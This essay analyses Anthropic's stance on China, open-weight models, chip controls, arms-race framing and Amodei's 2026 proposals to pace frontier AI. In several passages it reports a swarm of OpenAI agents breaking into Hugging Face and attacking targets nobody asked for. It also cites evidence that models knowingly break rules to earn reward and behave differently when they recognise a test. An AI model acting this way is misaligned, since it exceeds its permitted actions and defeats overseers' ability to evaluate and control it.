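Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described it as approaching the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed laboratories stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Sacks and other critics argued that rules meant to improve safety could make it harder for smaller competitors to release models.

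Two days later, a group of companies published an open letter against such restrictions. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), refers to the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose approach produced software that now supports most of the internet. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google. OpenAI joined after its chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced support. Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) called Anthropic's largest investor, also joined.

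The signatories had commercial reasons too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI signed even though it sells closed models, as Anthropic does. Anthropic could have signed too and avoided a week of bad publicity.

Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He conceded that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would "protect US AI companies from competition", but denied that this was his goal.

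He gave two reasons why a ban would not help. He most fears an authoritarian government with stronger AI than America's, and that government could train its best model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, whether or not American companies used its other models. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to do so. He asked instead for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

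Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute.

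A recent example supports the signatories. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the site's staff first tried using closed models in their defence. According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*, the models' restrictions got in the way because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff switched to a Chinese open model. This is one incident, and closed developers could fix the problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, but it does show that Amodei's case is stronger for biology than for hacking.

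Criticism continued after the statement. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought Amodei had "doubled down" on the risks of authoritarian AI and misuse. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) described a company isolated within its industry but in an extraordinarily strong position, with business customers still paying premium prices.

In July, Amodei called American businesses' use of Chinese models irrelevant to his main fear. That statement is also in tension with Anthropic's 2028 paper, which treats the world market as one front of the competition with China. He can reconcile the two, since a government may gain influence by supplying AI to Kenya that it would not gain by supplying it to Ohio. But in the world market, the national interest as Anthropic defines it is almost the same as Anthropic's sales abroad, so the charge of commercial self-interest is hardest to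 answer there.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and a third amended version on 17 November. It had to tell investors about risks to its business, and these included the kind of competition that Chinese laboratories provide.

Anthropic warned that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Customers would then have less reason to pay more for Claude, and "substantially all" of the company's revenue comes from its AI tools, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, so customers must use it 25% more for revenue to stay the same.

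The effect is visible at Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models. In August 2026 open models handled more than half of its text, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Even if Claude had handled all the remaining text, its average price would have been about twice that of open models for the same amount of text, and the real difference is probably larger. Open models seem to be taking the cheap, high-volume work first, while Anthropic keeps the customers who will pay for quality.

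More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A Claude model therefore earns most of its money in roughly the time open models take to catch up, which Epoch AI puts at about four months. Some customers may simply switch to each new version, but a longer lead would give Anthropic more time to charge a premium. The 12- to 24-month American lead it wants for national security would also be worth a great deal to it commercially.

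Anthropic also needs the money to meet its spending commitments, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts at about $895 billion as of 30 September, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter.

### How much would its proposals help it?

Chip controls would help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese rivals' training and leaving more chips for American buyers. Anthropic competes for computing power with companies that have far more money, and it told investors that export restrictions have already affected how the world's supply is allocated. But controls cannot remove models that already exist. An American company can run a published copy of Kimi on chips in the United States, which export rules don't cover, so controls would ease price competition only if they made future Chinese models weaker.

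Action against distillation would help Anthropic more directly. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that distillation could make its models less distinctive and let competitors launch products at lower cost. The law it asked for in May would make distillation an offence. But Amodei pointed out that the signatories of the July letter also wanted legal and commercial measures against distillation, so support for such measures extends well beyond closed laboratories.

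Compulsory tests would be harder for open developers to pass, even if the same rules applied to everyone. If a closed model helps users make a weapon, its developer can add safeguards and watch for misuse. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so its developer might have to train out the dangerous ability or not release the model. That is fair if the danger is real. The larger problem is that American law does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing must be global to work, and until China agrees, the rules would apply mainly to American developers, including those who publish open models.

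Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, the measure that would probably have raised Anthropic's sales fastest. He may have given up little by opposing it, since most of the industry was already against a ban, but this is still the clearest case in which Anthropic rejected a measure that favoured it.

### The costs Anthropic accepted

Anthropic estimated that its bar on Chinese-controlled customers put revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" at risk. The actual loss may have been smaller, since a company short of computing power can sell the capacity it denies one customer to someone else. Anthropic had warned investors that it might not have enough computing power to serve its customers adequately. Even so, the bar gave rivals a chance to win the customers it excluded, and a company interested only in profit would have had little reason to give them that chance.

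Anthropic's campaign against chip sales to China annoyed Nvidia, which has invested in Anthropic and makes chips it needs. It also put the company at odds with the Trump administration, which had approved those sales. People who accuse a company of regulatory capture usually mean that it has won over its regulators, but Anthropic's relations with the administration were poor. Its refusal to allow two military uses of Claude damaged them more than its views on China did.

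Amodei's view of chips also predates the competition from China. On 25 July 2023 he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and his first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the models on companies' servers. He wanted to preserve America's lead and keep the technology away from "bad actors". His advice was not unusual, since Washington had already restricted chip sales to China. But Anthropic had opened Claude to the public only that month and DeepSeek had not yet released a model, so he could hardly have been defending Claude's prices against Chinese rivals.

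Anthropic can also point to its legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose under Delaware law, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Trustees with no financial stake can elect directors who will make up a majority of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force a change of policy on China. But the founders also profit from the company's success, so the structure does not remove their own financial interest.

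### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 *Wired* reported on a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The region had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

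Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of AI. He still opposed building very large data centres for training in the Gulf, and he wanted investors who would have no say in the company. He acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give such governments some influence, and said Anthropic would have to refuse if they asked for more.

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's state investment fund, joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in early September 2025. Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese-controlled companies in the same week, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*.

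The two decisions are consistent if the danger lies in who gets chips and models. Qatar's fund received shares, not Claude's weights, and Amodei ranks China far above the Gulf states as a threat because it can build powerful AI itself. The decisions are harder to reconcile with his moral argument against autocracy. Anthropic later kept investors in China and Hong Kong out of its share offering, according to the Peruvian newspaper Gestión, so it sometimes refuses money because of an investor's home country. In the Gulf, it made an exception to a principle when following it became expensive. Amodei made no comparable exception for chip sales to China, but Anthropic would earn nothing from those sales.

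### Does the motive weaken the argument?

A commercial motive does not make an argument false. Huawei is short of advanced memory whether Anthropic or Epoch AI describes the shortage, and readers can check that claim without trusting either one. Likewise, Nvidia's warning that export controls help Huawei could be right even though Nvidia wants to sell more chips.

Anthropic gains if Washington acts on what it reports, so its motive matters more when it asks people to take its word, as it does about the hacking campaign. Its general claim about distillation is safer to rely on because American agencies and rival companies support it.

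The motive also matters to how laws are written. Congress could limit the distillation offence to fraud, which is what Anthropic says it objects to, so that no company could use its terms of service to determine which of its competitors had broken the law.

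## Does the framing feed an arms race?

The way Anthropic talks about China could do harm even if the company is sincere. Several critics believe that describing AI as a contest with Beijing makes the contest more likely and more dangerous. They have good evidence that talk of a race reduces support for caution in Washington, but much weaker evidence that it has made Beijing race. Anthropic's own statements plausibly had a large influence on only one American decision.

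### How a forecast could come true

The critics' argument has five steps:

1. Influential Americans describe AI as a race with China that will give the winner lasting power.
2. American companies build faster, and officials restrict China's access to chips.
3. China's leaders see a threat and speed up their own work.
4. Both sides spend less time on safety and share less of what they learn.
5. Each side points to the other's conduct as proof that it was right to race.

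Scholars of international relations call the problem in the third step a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. Anthropic wants chip controls to protect democracies, but they can look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China weak.

The worry that talk of an AI race could feed one predates Anthropic. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to argue that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, even if the race is only a story people tell. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, has since written *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".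 He fears the story could become self-fulfilling.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote a 2026 paper on how the technology industry spread the story. One of his co-authors describes its findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In early 2025 David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 as a reason Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules.

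Anthropic mainly uses the rivalry with China to argue for chip controls, and Amodei wants binding safety rules. But once lawmakers accept that China must not win, other companies can use that premise to argue against those rules.

There is also some evidence that the framing harms cooperation. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives attacked him for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. In July 2025 the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.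 This is one person's remark about a government document, but it is the most direct evidence here that American rhetoric weakens caution in China.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked the entente strategy within days of Amodei's essay. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued that if the West pursued it, China almost certainly would too, and both would cut corners on safety. He wrote that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but called this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes.

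His argument depends on his expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people, will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Developers can train a model not to say harmful things, but that doesn't ensure that its goals are harmless. He challenged those who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He said no company would have a good reason to keep such a plan secret, because it would be better off losing to a rival that could control AGI than to machines nobody could control.

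Tegmark proposed that countries concentrate on "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals such as developing medicines or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for aircraft and drugs, and would forbid AGI until a developer could show with numbers that it was safe. Jet engines, for example, must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour of use. The United States and China could each start without a treaty, then align their standards and press other countries to follow.

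The plan's main advantage is that neither government has to trust the other at the start. But Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, so regulators would need a reliable test of control, and he says the science of controlling such systems is still primitive. Each government would also have to believe that AGI would escape its own control, not only its rival's.

Even that belief might not be enough. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two sides race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. For example, suppose a hasty launch of AGI is equally dangerous to both countries, whichever one does it, and one government is sure that the other will launch next month. That government faces the same danger whether it waits or goes first, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice. To stop, each side needs good reason to believe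 that the other will stop too, which is why verification matters so much in proposals for cooperation.

### Is China racing?

Two years after Tegmark's essay, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Transformer gives several reasons to agree:

- China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry, to help the economy and offset an ageing population.
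- The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.
- The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require.
- China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's AI business have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have less capital than their American rivals. Chinese scientists disagree about how to build it. Some prominent ones think an AI must be able to act in the physical world before it can be general, so they put less faith in ever larger language models.

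This is good evidence about public policy, though a government could keep a secret programme out of its published plans or change course quickly after a breakthrough. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, chip controls may be one reason why China is not racing, and loosening them could make a race more likely, which would support Anthropic's position. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party's practical view of AI has changed little in six years, so it was much the same before the controls of October 2022.

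If China is not racing, Anthropic's picture of the contest is probably exaggerated, but American talk has also not yet produced the race the critics fear. Tegmark wrote that Western pursuit of the entente strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will follow. He could reply that Washington has not really pursued it, and Rendall and colleagues do cite the sale of H200 chips as a sign that the American government is not consistently racing either. The warning of a self-fulfilling prophecy is reasonable, and it could still come true, but two years of experience do not show that it was right.

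### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argues that the rivalry between the US and China exists regardless of what the company says about it. In the 2028 paper, it cites statements from both governments, the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips, and Chinese military strategists who hope AI will help them overtake the American army. This is real evidence of industrial and military rivalry, but it does not show a race to superintelligence. Anthropic's fear of repression and hacking doesn't depend on such a race, because China's government could use AI for both even if it thought of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

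Anthropic agrees with much of what critics say happens when the two countries are close in AI. It expects companies in both to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. But critics want to make the rivalry less intense, while Anthropic wants to make the gap so wide that the leader can be careful without losing its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts Amodei among the industry leaders who favour racing because they think a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first.

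Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in June 2024. He wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right, then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position. Rendall and colleagues raise three objections, which also apply to Anthropic's version:

- China would have to let America pull ahead. A government that feared a permanent defeat might attack first, and Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis.
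- Washington would have to use the lead for safety. The Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would share human goals.
- An American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

The first objection is less pressing than it sounds, because the authors doubt that either country would start a war over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. The second is harder to answer. A lead helps a careful leader by giving it time, but a careless leader can use that time to build faster. Anthropic can make promises about how it would use a lead, but not on behalf of its American competitors or the government.

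### A model that supports both sides

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

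Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret an enmity of 0.4, for example, to mean that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

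Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to overtake it. The calculation is:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must set its own safety below s − Δ.
2. If the second team does this and wins, the most it can expect is s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s.
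4. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e) × s, which means that s is no more than Δ ÷ e.

So the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team then has an expected payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes or gives way, so it has no reason to cut corners. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.5, for an expected payoff just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 for giving way.

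| Lead | Safety at enmity 1 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic can point to the table's columns, where a longer lead makes the leader safer, and its critics can point to the rows, where lower enmity does the same. Safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so a policy that increases both could make the leader either more or less safe. Suppose chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity was 0.5 beforehand, which gives a starting safety of 0.4. Safety would rise to 0.5 if the controls increased enmity to 0.6, but fall to 0.3 if they increased it to 1.

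The model also helps explain where Amodei and Tegmark disagree. At the highest enmity, a lead of 1 is just enough to allow complete safety. If complete safety would delay a developer by one year, a 12-month lead, the low end of what Anthropic hopes for, is enough. If the delay would be five years, even a 24-month lead allows a safety of only 0.4 at the highest enmity. Tegmark thinks the control problem is nowhere near solved, so he has little reason to think two years would be enough. This conversion from months to scores is only an illustration, but it shows that the value of a lead depends on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knows.

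Ding used the same paper against Anthropic in ChinAI. He doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he quoted a passage in which the effect of adding teams "is reversed" at higher capability. But that passage concerns the number of teams when each knows only its own ability. It suggests that extra competitors are not always dangerous, but it does not contradict the rule that a larger lead makes the leader safer.

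In a later version of the model, Bova and colleagues let competing companies pledge part of the winner's gains to good causes, which lowers the effective enmity because there is less to lose. If the winner pledged half, and everyone valued those causes as highly as winning, an enmity of 1 would fall to 0.5 and a leader with a lead of 0.3 would double its safety to 0.6. For countries, this favours making Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits generous to China. But his coalition would require members to give up AI-powered repression. If China's leaders saw those terms as no better than a disaster, the offer would leave the enmity at 1. They would also have to believe the promise, and Bova and colleagues warn that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

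### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Each team feels the same enmity towards every other, the teams know the safety levels for certain, and they choose at once instead of reacting to one another over years. The model also takes the lead and the enmity as given, although the dispute over Anthropic is about how policy changes them. It leaves out theft, war and what the winner does with its power, except to the extent that the enmity reflects a rival's fear of that power.

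For Anthropic's argument, the most important omission is who the teams are. The formula uses the gap between first and second place, and the American laboratories are closest to one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If China fell two years behind, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still press each other to release models quickly.

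Anthropic could answer that the American government can regulate companies in the United States, and would be more willing to if China were far behind. That is plausible, but the benefit of the lead then depends on laws that Congress has not passed. Amodei has also asked American companies to slow down together, which would be unnecessary if a lead over China were enough to make them careful.

In the model, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50% risk of disaster when neither team knows either capability and 67% when both teams know both. Public estimates of how many months China is behind could therefore do harm even if they are accurate. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build trust and reach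 agreements.

### How careful are Chinese laboratories?

Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, so it would be more dangerous if they caught up or led. According to the 2028 paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. When the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking method on an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic adds that in April 2026 independent testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about CBRN weapons than leading American models.

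The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss, even though the American agency belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But it measures resistance to only one jailbreak, on a model from May 2025. The figure of 3 out of 13 counts only laboratories that published test results, and a laboratory can test a model without publishing. DeepSeek had given the first R1 some safety training, so the company was not indifferent to safety, although the training evidently did little against a determined user.

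Both figures mainly concern misuse by people. Tegmark, like Rendall and colleagues, is more worried about losing control of AI, and American developers do not have a clean record on control. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations into OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn a reward. They also cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra among the evidence that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they can. Published safety tests are useful to outsiders, but they are less reassuring when the model can recognise the test.

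Some people in China also take AI safety seriously. Anthropic accepts that more and more Chinese researchers and policy experts worry about it, but maintains that this has not brought Chinese laboratories up to American standards. Rendall and colleagues cite a December 2025 article in *Nature* on China's plan to lead the world in regulating AI. A laboratory that trails its rivals and lacks chips has a strong reason to put its resources into capability first, so the competition may cause some of the difference in safety.

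### Has Anthropic changed any decision?

The idea of an AI race with China was well established before Anthropic began speaking publicly. Transformer traces it to 2017, when Beijing announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that American policy shifted in 2021 and 2022 from preventing misuse of AI in general to slowing China.

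The October 2022 chip controls came before Anthropic released Claude. A *Wired* report cited by Transformer traces the work behind them to a small group of officials who had overlapped at a Washington research centre and a White House office. Ding notes that several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, so some influence ran from the government to the company.

Transformer calls Amodei a key figure in spreading the ideas behind these policies. The claim is somewhat credible because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic, so the publication has little reason to be hostile. But Amodei can be prominent in the debate without changing its outcome. Under Trump, several senior officials rejected the idea that AGI was close, and the administration defined victory as getting the world to use American technology. Anthropic lost the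 arguments over the Diffusion Rule and the H200, and the chip measures of late 2026 had other, better-documented causes.

The White House memorandum on distillation is the decision Anthropic is most likely to have influenced. It came two months after Anthropic's first accusations, but OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints, so Anthropic was probably one of several causes. The memorandum also responded to alleged fraud, which Washington might have acted on even if it did not believe it was in a race.

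No decision in Beijing is known to have resulted from Anthropic's statements. China's AI plan and its chip fund both predate the company. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. That fits the critics' account of shrinking cooperation but isn't evidence of Anthropic's influence. Chinese state media pay enough attention to Amodei to have published criticism of him. However, Beijing makes such decisions in private, so the lack of a visible link is only weak evidence that there was none.

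Policies are more likely than essays to provoke a response. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead China to retaliate, and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The chip bills that Amodei endorsed would, if Congress passes them, give Beijing something much more concrete to react to than his description of the contest.

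## Can Anthropic ask for a slowdown and a lead over China at once?

In the autumn of 2026 Amodei asked American companies to improve their models more slowly, while still asking Washington to hold China back. The two requests are compatible if the American lead is longer than the delay caused by the slowdown, or if China slows down as well. The present lead is probably long enough for the short waits he wants Congress to require, but it is too short for the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain.

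### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was what he calls recursive self-improvement. AI had been helping to build its own successors since about the summer, and he feared that progress would outrun developers' ability to understand and control their models. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

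He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models can, so he now sees a good use for extra time. By pacing he means that companies keep training models but take long enough to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
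2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with proper attention to verification.

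Amodei accepts that the last step "will require cooperation with China" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), but he also calls a Chinese lead a grave danger to the United States and the world. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an article in a newsletter on AI and education, he concludes that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if they slowed by more. Amodei therefore repeated his requests for curbs on chips, chipmaking machines, smuggling, remote access and distillation. Anthropic had wanted those curbs in May to secure American leadership, and in September they were also meant to allow time for a slowdown.

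Amodei argues that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that China would be dangerous even if it avoided that risk. So Bauschard is not quite fair when he says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey China's government. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks is weaker, because in the same essay he describes the OpenAI swarm and admits that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

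### Five principles for a law

Amodei published the second part on 30 November. He had come to believe that the country needed legislation, and he outlined five principles for it:

- Risk assessment. A company would assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or testers they license, would look for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. They would also test how well the company protects its weights. The government could block a model's release, its training or its internal use.
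- Embedded evaluators. The voluntary commitment of September would become compulsory.
- A speed limit on self-improvement. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Pacing the frontier. A company would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing its models further.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes the first two in the most detail. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises all five. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. While the new model is barred from the work, people can study it, and the loop in which each model speeds up the next cannot accelerate out of control.

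Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm. He paired this proposal with the three chip bills before Congress. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers people who worry about China by arguing that America has other ways to restrain China, must weigh that worry against safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

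### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

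Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone.

A technology writer objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's account of the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original pretraining date, and only Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and when that work is finished. But its share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the writer accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter if Anthropic let them publish what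 they saw.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Slowing down therefore mainly weakens Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. America's lead over China depends on its best model, whichever company makes it, so Anthropic can slow down alone without shortening that lead much. The security work may even protect the lead by making Claude's weights harder to steal. Slowing down conflicts with staying ahead when a law slows every American laboratory.

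### The lead as a budget of time

If democracies can slow only by the length of their lead, a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. The calculations below are illustrative and assume that Chinese laboratories keep their present speed and that each month American laboratories lose shortens the lead by a month. The 4-month lead is close to current estimates, and 12 to 24 months is the lead Anthropic hopes for.

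| Slowdown by all American laboratories | From a 4-month lead | From a 12-month lead | From a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wait of 60 to 90 days | 1 to 2 months left | 9 to 10 months left | 21 to 22 months left |
| Two such waits in a year | Level, or China up to 2 months ahead | 6 to 8 months left | 18 to 20 months left |
| An extra year | China 8 months ahead | Level | 12 months left |
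| An extra two years | China 20 months ahead | China 12 months ahead | Level |

The "extra year or two" is as long as the lead Anthropic hopes for. If America slowed that much and China did not, the two countries would reach the most dangerous models at the same time, which is close to the outcome Amodei fears most. He writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but a slowdown of that length would preserve the lead only if China slowed down too. In November he put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On these assumptions, even a 12-month lead would allow only one extra year.

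The first two rows overstate the delay the waits would cause, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. Three months of work without it would equal 2.4 months with it, so the wait would set research back by 0.6 months. The setback would be 1.5 months if the new model doubled the speed of research and 2.7 months if it multiplied the speed by ten. The speed limit therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to research and much more when self-improvement takes off, as it should.

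But a wait that uses little of the lead also adds little delay. At 0.6 months each, it would take 20 waits to gain one extra year. The speed limit gives people up to three months to study each new model, which is valuable in itself, but the year or two would have to come mostly from the fifth principle, the safety thresholds. Those could hold up a model for as long as it failed them, so nobody can say in advance how much of the lead they would use.

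The size of the lead available for a slowdown is also hard to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause. The British institute estimates the gap at four to seven months, and that three-month range is about as long as one 90-day wait.

### Would Chinese laboratories slow down too?

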